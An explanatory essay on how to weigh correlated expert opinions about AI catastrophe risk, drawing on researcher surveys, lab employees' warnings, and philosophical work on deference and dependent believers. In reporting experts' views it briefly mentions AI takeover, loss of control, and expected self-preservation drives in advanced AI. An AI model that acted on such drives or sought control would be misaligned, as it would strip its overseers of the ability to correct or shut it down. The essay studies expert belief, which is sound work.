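# Aggregating correlated expert opinions on AI catastrophe risk

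## Why counting experts on AI catastrophe can mislead

Estimates of the probability that advanced AI will cause a global catastrophe are judgments, because there is no record of past cases from which to compute a frequency. AI researchers, forecasters and employees of AI companies give estimates or sign warnings, and readers have to decide how much these opinions together should count. Statisticians call combining several probability estimates into one by a stated rule "pooling". The most familiar rules, such as taking the median, give every person equal weight.

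Giving each expert one vote makes sense when they have studied a question separately, but many experts on AI catastrophe have not. They belong to camps, which are groups of people who have similar estimates and share sources, teachers or arguments. Opinions within a camp are dependent, meaning that one member's opinion helps predict another's even when the truth is already known. Some camps are worried and others are sceptical, so a head count can mislead in either direction.

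### Survey estimates, 2023 to 2026

The survey that made news most recently was about policy, so its result doesn't show how likely researchers think catastrophe is. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Researchers may want to slow down whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or 60%, or because they mainly fear for jobs.

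For probabilities, people still cite an older source, the 2023 round of a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. AI Impacts also ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a modelling paper from November 2026, takes its survey figure, medians of 5 to 10%, from the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes that round. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Random subsets received different versions of the extinction question to test the effect of wording.

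The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys three groups in waves: AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, from May and June 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a smaller survey, in which the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the 2023 question.

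| Population | Date | Question | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues), 1,321 answers | October 2023 | Chance that AI advances lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
| Same survey, 661 answers | October 2023 | Same outcome, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| Same survey, 655 answers | October 2023 | Same outcome, within 100 years | 5% |
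| Experts on the panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| Same panel | May–June 2026 | Same, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Published March 2026 | Adapted from the first question above | 40–60% bin |

These rows measure different outcomes. An AI takeover that killed few people would count under the 2023 wording but not the panel's, while a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, followed by recovery, would count only under the panel's. The panel's figures are also conditional on the pace of AI progress, so getting an overall probability from them requires a separate estimate of how likely rapid progress is. The same experts gave a 62% chance to a far smaller event by 2050, one with at least 50 deaths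 or $100 billion in damage, but their median for the large catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress was 0.08%, and a careless headline could report either figure as "what AI experts think".

The result also depends on whether a report uses the median or the mean. The first 2023 question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of respondents with high estimates pulled the mean up.

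The results also depend on who is surveyed. The Harvard audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The paper attributes the difference to several factors: people chose to attend, the question had an extra qualification ("unimpeded"), the answers were binned, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Self-selection alone could heavily skew an audience's mean.

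Critics have also suspected that worried people were overrepresented in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts has a good reply. Its invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%. So an excess of worried respondents did not produce the headline figure. But if people who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same median as the whole sample, many of the 2,778 answers cannot rest on a separate study of the question. Only about one in ten respondents reported having thought about it extensively. Grace and colleagues note that those who had thought more gave higher estimates, which could mean that they had learned something or that worried people are more likely to keep thinking about it.

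Question wording can also shift the answers of everyone who sees it, and a larger sample does not remove that shift. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outdo humans at every task, the date given a 50% chance was 17 years away with one question format and 34 years away with another. Answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% across versions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and raised an objection that applies to all the versions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

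Head counts cited in support of scepticism can mislead too. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024 and found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. They think that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of researchers' views, and the format effects above give them some support. But a person's greatest worry is a poor measure of the probability they assign to extinction. Someone who puts that probability at 5% can consistently worry more about malicious use, which was the most common answer at about 11%. The same group of researchers could therefore produce both the 3% result and a 5% estimate of extinction risk.

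### A statement and a week of warnings

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities outpacing anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one. The statement gives no probabilities and does not mention extinction.

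Signatories had different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". A count of signatures treats the two as equivalent. The wording is uniform because everybody endorsed the same text, and the list omits employees who read the statement and declined to sign, so it can't show what share agreed. Anthropic employees who signed also had little to fear from their employer, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed too. The count does show that a request of this kind has wide support inside the companies, including among their chief scientists, but it doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

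The September warnings began with one person, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who doubts such predictions, says the thread drew more than 170 million views within days. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered the reactions under a headline that referred to nine experts.

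Their claims differ a good deal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI is among the nine, though he wrote that he did not know how likely he thought literal extinction was. He thought there were many ways for AI to go badly and that humanity would need luck to avoid them all.

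Coxon's most quoted claim is about what other people believe. Wang and Turner confirm it, and as insiders they are well placed to know. They provide much less evidence on whether the belief is correct, and "could" is compatible with 1% as well as with 60%. Few of the people speaking that week gave figures. Besides Hubinger, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports an estimate of 10% or more from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Hubinger's similar figure covers ten years, which makes it a stronger claim than 10% with no deadline. Ten per cent is also the sort of round number people give when they mean "far too high".

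Hubinger, Wang and Turner all posted their remarks in response to Coxon's, and Wolfe posted his in response to Hubinger's. That explains why they spoke in the same week, but it doesn't show that they formed their opinions that week or took them from Coxon. Turner's job had already been to think about how to prevent this outcome. Evidence that opinions share an origin has to come from elsewhere, such as a history of working together. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and mentions that Christiano wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Their shared work doesn't discredit either man, but an outsider should not count Christiano's warning and Amodei's signature as fully independent.

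Matching numbers in the literature need the same care. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adds that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Greenblatt's estimate corroborates the first only to the extent that he reached it independently, and the match alone cannot show whether he did.

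### Ten forecasters and one thermometer

Suppose a town wants to know whether there was frost overnight. At this time of year frost comes one night in five, so the prior, meaning the probability before seeing the evidence, is 20%. A thermometer reads below zero on 80% of frosty nights and, wrongly, on 20% of frost-free nights. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, is therefore 80 divided by 20, or 4.

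Now ten forecasters all report frost. If each has read a separate thermometer with its own faults, every report multiplies the odds by 4, so odds that start at 1 to 4 end at 262,144 to 1. If all ten have read the same thermometer, they agree just as perfectly, but the town has only one reading. The same starting odds then become even, and the probability of frost is 50%.

What separates the two cases is conditional independence: given the truth, knowing one person's opinion tells you nothing more about another's. For two reports A and B,

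P(A and B | frost) = P(A | frost) × P(B | frost),

and likewise for nights without frost. Two separate thermometers both read below zero on 64% of frosty nights and 4% of others, a likelihood ratio of 16. Two people reading one thermometer both see a sub-zero figure on 80% and 20% of nights, and the ratio stays at 4. The words "given the truth" are essential. Competent forecasters with separate instruments will agree often, simply because they are tracking the same weather, so agreement by itself is no sign of copying.

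Real cases mostly lie between these two. Ten thermometers from one factory batch may all read a little low while each also has small faults of its own. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two people's errors move together. Here it usually ranges from 0, for unrelated instruments, to 1, for a single shared one.

People who pool forecasts often work in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so that they can add independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying odds. Suppose a reader starts at the 2023 median of 5%, which is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 in log odds, and thinks a laboratory researcher's public warning is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. (The factor of two is invented for this example.) One warning adds ln 2, or 0.69, which raises the log odds to −2.25 and the probability to 9.5%. Nine warnings, treated as conditionally independent, add 6.24 and raise the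 probability to 96%. If the nine together carry only as much evidence as one, the probability is still only 9.5%.

Using a smaller factor does not fix the method. At 1.1 per name, nine warnings raise the reader's estimate only to 11%, which seems sensible, but 1,171 signatures would still produce odds of about 10^47 to 1. A petition cannot justify that much certainty about anything, so the reader has to drop the independence assumption, however little weight each name gets.

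### Errors that nobody can score

A weather service can measure how correlated its thermometers' errors are by comparing each thermometer with the true temperature over a few hundred nights and computing ρ. Nobody can do this for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which happens at most once. If it happens, there may be no survivors to check the forecasts. If it hasn't happened by 2100, that outcome will provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. For example, superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. Survival would favour that forecast over one of 10% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (99.62% to 90%). Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. Slow and rapid progress cannot both occur, so the panel's forecasts for at least one of them can never be tested.

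The spread of answers reveals only some of the error in them. Grace and colleagues point out that when respondents give very different answers, only a limited number can be close to the truth. Individual errors must therefore be large. But an error that everyone shares doesn't affect the spread. If every estimate were too high or too low by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the answers would be scattered exactly as widely as if they centred on the truth.

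The remaining evidence about ρ is indirect. Some comes from tracing who taught, read and persuaded whom. Some will come from questions that resolve within a few years, such as whether the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, to which the median expert on the panel gave 50%. Errors on such questions can be measured, but whether experts whose errors are correlated on regulation also have correlated errors on extinction will remain a matter of judgment.

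## How members of a camp come to share a view

Tracing where a group's opinions came from means finding out what its members read, whom they trusted, how they came to be in the group and what question they answered. Members of a camp, whether sceptical or worried, can come to agree by at least five routes, and most camps show several at once.

| Route | Causal chain | Effect on the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
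| Common data | State of the world → one body of evidence → each member's opinion | If the evidence misleads, everyone errs together |
| Common argument or model | One argument → how each member reads the evidence → each member's opinion | A false premise carries over into every estimate |
| Deference | Evidence → one person's opinion → the opinions of those who trust that person | Followers repeat the leader's error |
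| Selection | Separately formed opinions → who joins, attends or answers → the opinions that get counted | People who reached other conclusions are missing |
| Common wording | One question → the number each respondent writes down | Every answer shifts in the same direction |

### Agreement caused by the truth

Agreement is harmless when only the truth causes it, as when forecasters read separate thermometers on the same frosty night. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) give the example of jurors who all respond to what the defendant did, but who are also all inclined to see the good in people when the weather is sunny. The weather makes their opinions correlated even when every defendant is guilty, and this kind of correlation makes a head count misleading.

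An example with invented numbers shows how shared evidence can make a majority less reliable. Suppose each of 101 people answers yes-or-no questions correctly 62% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time, and adding more people brings that figure arbitrarily close to 100%, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. Now suppose instead that they share evidence that points to the right answer on 80% of questions, where each person is right 70% of the time, and misleads them on the other 20%, where each is right only 30% of the time. Each person is as reliable as before, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, and a million people would do no better. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the common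 circumstances are favourable.

AI catastrophe doesn't quite fit the jury example, because a future event cannot cause opinions today. Dietrich and Spiekermann have a closer case, in which jurors learn that the defendant had bought cyanide, a purchase that influences their opinions and also made the murder easier. Similarly, how hard advanced AI is to control can influence both what experts think now and what eventually happens. But their theorem does not hold if several people's opinions help to cause the outcome, as experts' opinions would if governments acted on their warnings about AI.

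### Common data

Shared data alone can push experts very close together. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model experts who all see the same cues, meaning pieces of information such as medical tests or economic indicators. Each expert takes a weighted average of the cues and adds some random noise. The correlation between two experts' opinions then depends on five things: the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how unevenly an expert weights them, how similar the two experts' weights are, and how noisy the experts are. If the two are equally noisy and weight the cues equally unevenly, the correlation is

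r = [c + (1 − c) Σwᵢvᵢ] / {[c + (1 − c) Σwᵢ²] × (1 + δ)}

Here c is the correlation between cues, w and v are the two experts' weights (each set adds up to 1), and δ is the ratio of noise to signal.

In an example with four cues, c = 0.5 and δ = 1/9, one expert gives the cues weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other uses the same weights in reverse order. Then Σwᵢvᵢ is 0.20, Σwᵢ² is 0.30, and r is 0.83, compared with 0.90 if their weights were identical. The experts rank the evidence in opposite orders of importance, but their answers still match closely because the cues overlap so much. With uncorrelated cues, r drops to 0.60. Broomell and Budescu found that over most of the range of realistic values, the correlation between cues matters more than the similarity of the weights.

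Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who estimated the value of real players from four or five statistics. In the group whose statistics were most strongly correlated (0.74), the players' estimates correlated at 0.88, while the model predicted 0.92. In the group with the least correlated statistics (0.27), the estimates correlated at 0.61, close to the predicted 0.60. The groups were tiny, but the correlations in all four ranked in the order the model predicted. Correlations this high are also common among professionals. Studies that Broomell and Budescu cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic forecasting.

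These are correlations between opinions, so they include the harmless agreement that comes from being right. Broomell and Budescu calculated how much agreement the experts' accuracy alone would produce, and found that actual agreement is usually much higher. In their example, two experts' opinions correlate at 0.4. If their cues predict the truth well, the experts are usefully different. If the cues predict it poorly, the same correlation means that the experts are too similar and that more informative advisers probably exist. Nobody knows how well the cues predict the truth about AI catastrophe, so even a measured correlation would be hard to interpret. Like the spread of survey answers, it would also miss a bias that everyone shared.

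Worried and sceptical researchers can read the same benchmark results, safety tests and incident reports. This shared evidence can cause the same errors in both camps, but it can't explain why they disagree.

### Common arguments and models

The camps seem to differ largely in how they use the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and concerned forecasters work through their disagreement together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other, and they remained about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe. The participants also identified short-term cruxes, which are questions whose answers ought to change people's minds, but one of the best would be expected to close only about one point of that gap. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments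 with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. Members of each group thus shared a rule about what counts as good evidence, and if that rule is wrong, they all err in the same direction.

Many sceptical forecasters start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This works well for some risks, such as natural plagues. *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the 2022 forecasting tournament, puts their historical rate at about 25% per century, or about 20% between 2022 and 2100, before adjusting for better medicine. Forecasters who all start from this rate will agree with one another, and centuries of records support them.

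AI has no track record from which to estimate the risk of catastrophe, so a forecaster has to decide which past cases resemble it. One option is past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Another is cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one, which suggest a much higher risk. If a hundred forecasters all choose past technologies, they will all arrive at low estimates, and their agreement will rest on one debatable choice. Critics see the same weakness in a worried camp that relies on one theoretical argument.

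More has been written about how arguments spread among people worried about AI risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical path in which a student joins a university group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and takes a job at an AI company. It identifies four channels through which the community develops and passes on its ideas: forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that many prominent researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with drawing them into the field. A small, close-knit group of donors with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, pays for much of the training. (The largest of these donors,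 Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.) This is good evidence that members met the same arguments, but not of how much those arguments changed anyone's estimate, since a person can read *Superintelligence* and reject it.

Co-authorship is a rough measure of who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to compare AI safety with AI ethics. Ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as bias and often regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. So researchers in each field mostly hear their own side's arguments from their closest colleagues. The division is less clean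 than this, because the study labelled fields by keyword, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers matched keywords from both.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a survey to examine the beliefs of 111 AI experts. (P(doom) is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, a low threshold, so these clusters are only loose tendencies.

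Many respondents hardly knew the arguments they were implicitly judging. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It is basic to the case for worry, yet 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising systems more capable than people, the figure was 58%. (Field's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the results section gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

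Field suggests that some scepticism stems from this unfamiliarity. If so, many sceptics can share the same gap in knowledge, and their agreement is weak evidence against an argument that few of them have considered. But the correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, and it may partly reflect that people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Reading one short passage, usually a warning about technology, hardly changed anyone's views.

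Another of Field's results suggests some independence. About half of the respondents (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so many accept the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. They may have got it from films, but probably not from the safety literature. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence to an outsider than the agreement of another safety fellowship graduate. Field's sample is not fully independent either, since only about 10% of those invited replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

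### Deference

Deference means adopting another person's estimate because it is theirs. An independent impression, by contrast, is what you would believe from your own assessment, leaving out what others think. Deferring is often sensible for the person deferring, but it can mislead a third person who counts the leader's and followers' estimates as separate pieces of evidence.

The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* urged people to name their sources when giving estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and suggested that people may also leave their sources unnamed when discussing p(doom). In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people discuss AI risk, answered the post's survey by naming whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines.

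*Deference on AI timelines* reports that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves, meaning their own independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Both were given at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Awarding three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

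The organisers then grouped sources whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bioanchors", a forecasting report by Cotra, in an Open Philanthropy cluster, Yudkowsky and MIRI in a second cluster, and Kokotajlo on his own. By this grouping, someone who deferred to Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano was drawing largely on one line of argument, though they might have felt that they were consulting three authorities.

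The survey is now old, though no later one of its kind seems to have replaced it. Anyone could respond, so the 91 respondents may not represent even the users of the two forums. It covered timelines, not catastrophe. It also recorded whom respondents deferred to but not how much, and they had to decide how much checking makes an impression independent. Commenters suspected that the survey understated deference, because some of the less popular sources probably defer to the leading ones and people like to say that they have their own views. The survey also doesn't show how many sceptics take their low estimates from a prominent sceptic such as Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who puts the risk below 1%, and nobody seems to have asked them.

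Partial deference is harder to spot than outright copying. Suppose Ada puts the probability of catastrophe at 40%. Ben's independent impression is 10%, but he respects Ada, so he averages the two and says 25%. Cara's independent impression is also 10%. She gives it half the weight and gives Ada's and Ben's stated figures a quarter each, so she says about 21%. A reader who averages the three stated figures gets 29%, although the average of the three independent impressions is 20%. Ada's impression has influenced all three stated figures, and the reader can't tell this from the figures alone.

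Some people try to prevent this. A commenter on Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines* wrote that they usually state probabilities close to the view they hold before deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". They added that they could not fully separate that view from deference, because it had come from talking to many different people. People who don't try to separate the two must mix them even more in their published estimates.

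### Selection

Selection can produce a unanimous group in which nobody has influenced anybody. Suppose 2,000 people study AI risk separately and 5% of them conclude that catastrophe is more likely than not. Those 100 change careers, found organisations and meet once a year. Anyone who surveys the meeting will find that all 100 agree. They reached their judgments separately, but the survey leaves out the other 1,900 people, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from the agreement.

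The Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, is a current example. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had medians of 5 to 10% for a similar outcome. The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who already believed these risks deserve attention.

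One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, polled them, and presented the result as the view of leaders in AI safety. The critic estimated that this cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk. They replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organisers lacked full data on this. The disputed memos argued for more attention to people using AI to seize power, so they bear mainly on another result, that 73% wanted more resources for that problem, and much less on the 25%.

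Another commenter listed five clusters that care about existential risk and that a single meeting can easily underrepresent:

- MIRI
- Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to development
- academic machine learning
- a loosely defined group working on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety
- Anthropic

An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented.

Risk estimates at the summit ran from 5% to 95%, a factor of 361 in odds, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. The estimates would not vary this much if everyone had adopted one person's number or one model's output, so treating the summit as a single opinion goes too far. The spread doesn't rule out a shared error on top of the individual ones, however. The group agreed much more closely on timelines, with half of the respondents putting the date by which artificial general intelligence is 50%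 likely between 2031 and 2036. Members of a camp can evidently depend on one another more for some questions than for others.

The Harvard event of March 2026 makes it possible to roughly separate selection from persuasion. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction, and a physicist, Greg Kestin, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. The two men also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate was already 50.5% before the talk, and the shared argument raised it by about six points, to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down, while among the ten self-described experts, none moved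 up and two moved down. Because the 29 who became more worried had all heard the same argument, an outsider should not count them as 29 independent pieces of evidence.

Selection affects groups with low estimates too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds it plausible that people who are too pessimistic in general are more likely to study catastrophic risks and become experts on them. Superforecasters who are too optimistic, by contrast, find out when their forecasts fail. This is a fair reason to suspect the specialists' estimates, but superforecasters could also be biased. They earned their status on questions that resolve quickly, and few such questions involve unprecedented disasters, so habitually putting the probability of those disasters near zero would rarely have hurt their scores. Kestin and Soares point out that AI researchers' choice of career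 could also bias them towards low estimates, since anyone who thought the technology likely to kill everyone would have had a reason to do something else.

### Common wording

A question's wording affects all its respondents, even those who have never met or read the same books. In the Harvard study, respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This encourages everyone to set aside regulation, so it probably raises every answer. The answer format can also raise estimates. Attendees chose among seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". Everyone who chose that range was counted as 2.5% in the mean, even someone who thought the probability was one in a million.

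In the same study, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The question used the exact words of a well-known 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. When other groups were asked with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Since the wording was the same, the differences must come from who was asked and when.

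The wording of a question can also make a panel look more sceptical than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's question to its panel leaves out takeovers that kill few people, so everyone who mainly fears those will give a lower estimate.

An ambiguous question can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. At the summit, one respondent did not count a future as human disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in itself. Two attendees with identical expectations could therefore have written down 10% and 50%, and part of the summit's wide range may come from attendees interpreting the question differently.

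## When one more dependent believer adds evidence

An outsider who has already counted one expert's opinion must decide how much weight to give a second expert who learned from the first. Ignoring the second opinion is as crude as counting it in full, because students sometimes find their teachers' mistakes. Philosophers have argued about such cases for at least 25 years, and much of the argument concerns a test that Alvin Goldman proposed.

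Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that novices choosing between rival experts, with no opinion of their own to rely on, should not always side with the expert who has more supporters. The counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, so a rule that gives weight to every reliable person would count all of them. Goldman thinks a novice who knows how the followers form their beliefs should count only the guru.

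### A likelihood ratio for followers

The reason comes from probability theory. If A and B both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio of their two beliefs together is

[P(A believes | true) / P(A believes | false)] × [P(B agrees | A believes, true) / P(B agrees | A believes, false)]

The left-hand factor is the evidence from A alone, and the right-hand factor is what B adds. If B follows A blindly, B will agree with A whether the claim is true or false, so the right-hand factor is 1 and the novice learns nothing from B.

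The table below uses invented numbers. The claim starts at even odds, and A believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so A's belief alone raises the probability to 80%.

| Follower | Agrees with A if the claim is true | Agrees with A if it is false | Ratio | Probability after A and this follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always copies A | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Checks A's reasoning and rejects some errors | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
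| Judges separately and is as reliable as A | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

The separate judge agrees with A least often, and that agreement adds the most evidence. If all three agree with A, and the checker and the separate judge make unrelated mistakes, the combined odds are 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. A novice who treated all four people as independent judges would get odds of 256 to 1.

B can copy A imperfectly and still add no evidence. Goldman points out that someone who follows A only 80% or 40% of the time adds nothing if that percentage is the same for true and false claims, and he calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) describes a similar case. Chad rolls a die before each exam question, copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, and writes the opposite if he does. If Beth is right five times in six, Chad is right 72% of the time, so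 he would be a useful source on his own. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six, which is not evidence about the exam question.

Goldman describes two ways B can add evidence. B may reach the belief independently of A, for example by running a separate experiment. Or B may hear A's reasons, think of objections that A never considered, and find that none of them succeeds. In both cases, if A had made a mistake, B might have avoided it.

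The smaller side in a split among experts can therefore have the stronger evidence. With the reliability figures from the table, ten believers who all copy one leader supply odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a claim, while two independent dissenters supply odds of 16 to 1 against it. Together, they lower the claim's probability from 50% to 20%, even though believers outnumber dissenters ten to two.

Novices rarely know who copied whom, so the dispute is partly about what to assume by default. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether another holds the same view, and so may count how many experts hold each view. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often both been influenced by a third expert, even if neither has influenced the other. But he allowed that novices could presume partial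 independence where scientists can be expected to criticise one another. For AI catastrophe, Goldman's default seems safer, given how much the members of each camp have in common.

### Followers who choose their leaders well

David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. In their Portuguese overview of the debate, *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain the objection with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Suppose several sensible people believe it will be cold tomorrow only because a particular meteorologist predicted it. They may be bad at forecasting the weather themselves but good at judging meteorologists. Their trust is then a reason to think the meteorologist is competent, and so to expect cold weather.

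An invented example shows how much such followers can add. Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). The forecaster's prediction alone raises the novice's probability from 50% to 70%. Then a follower who knows nothing about the weather repeats the prediction. She adopts 80% of the predictions that good forecasters make and only 30% of those from useless ones. She therefore repeats this forecaster's true predictions 62% of the time and the false ones 38% of the time, a ratio of 1.6, which raises the novice's probability to 79%. Ten such followers bring it to 90%, and more cannot raise it further, because even a good forecaster is wrong 10% of the time.

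Coady is therefore right that people who never examine a claim can still provide evidence for it. Goldman's algebra still holds, because these followers pass his test of being more likely to agree when the claim is true. But they add only information about the leader, which no longer helps once the novice is sure how good the leader is.

Coady's argument also requires that followers can tell good leaders from bad. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate science. Climate scientists are well placed to recognise competent colleagues, so a layperson has reason to side with the majority even if most of its members rely on the work of a few. Coady defends rumours in a similar way, claiming that they usually become more credible as they spread, but Alexandra is not persuaded. People who share false beliefs will find a false rumour plausible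 if it fits those beliefs, as antisemitic Europeans in the Middle Ages did with the blood libel. Workplace rumours, by contrast, tend to be accurate, because those who hear them have a stake in the truth, often have relevant information and know which colleagues are reliable.

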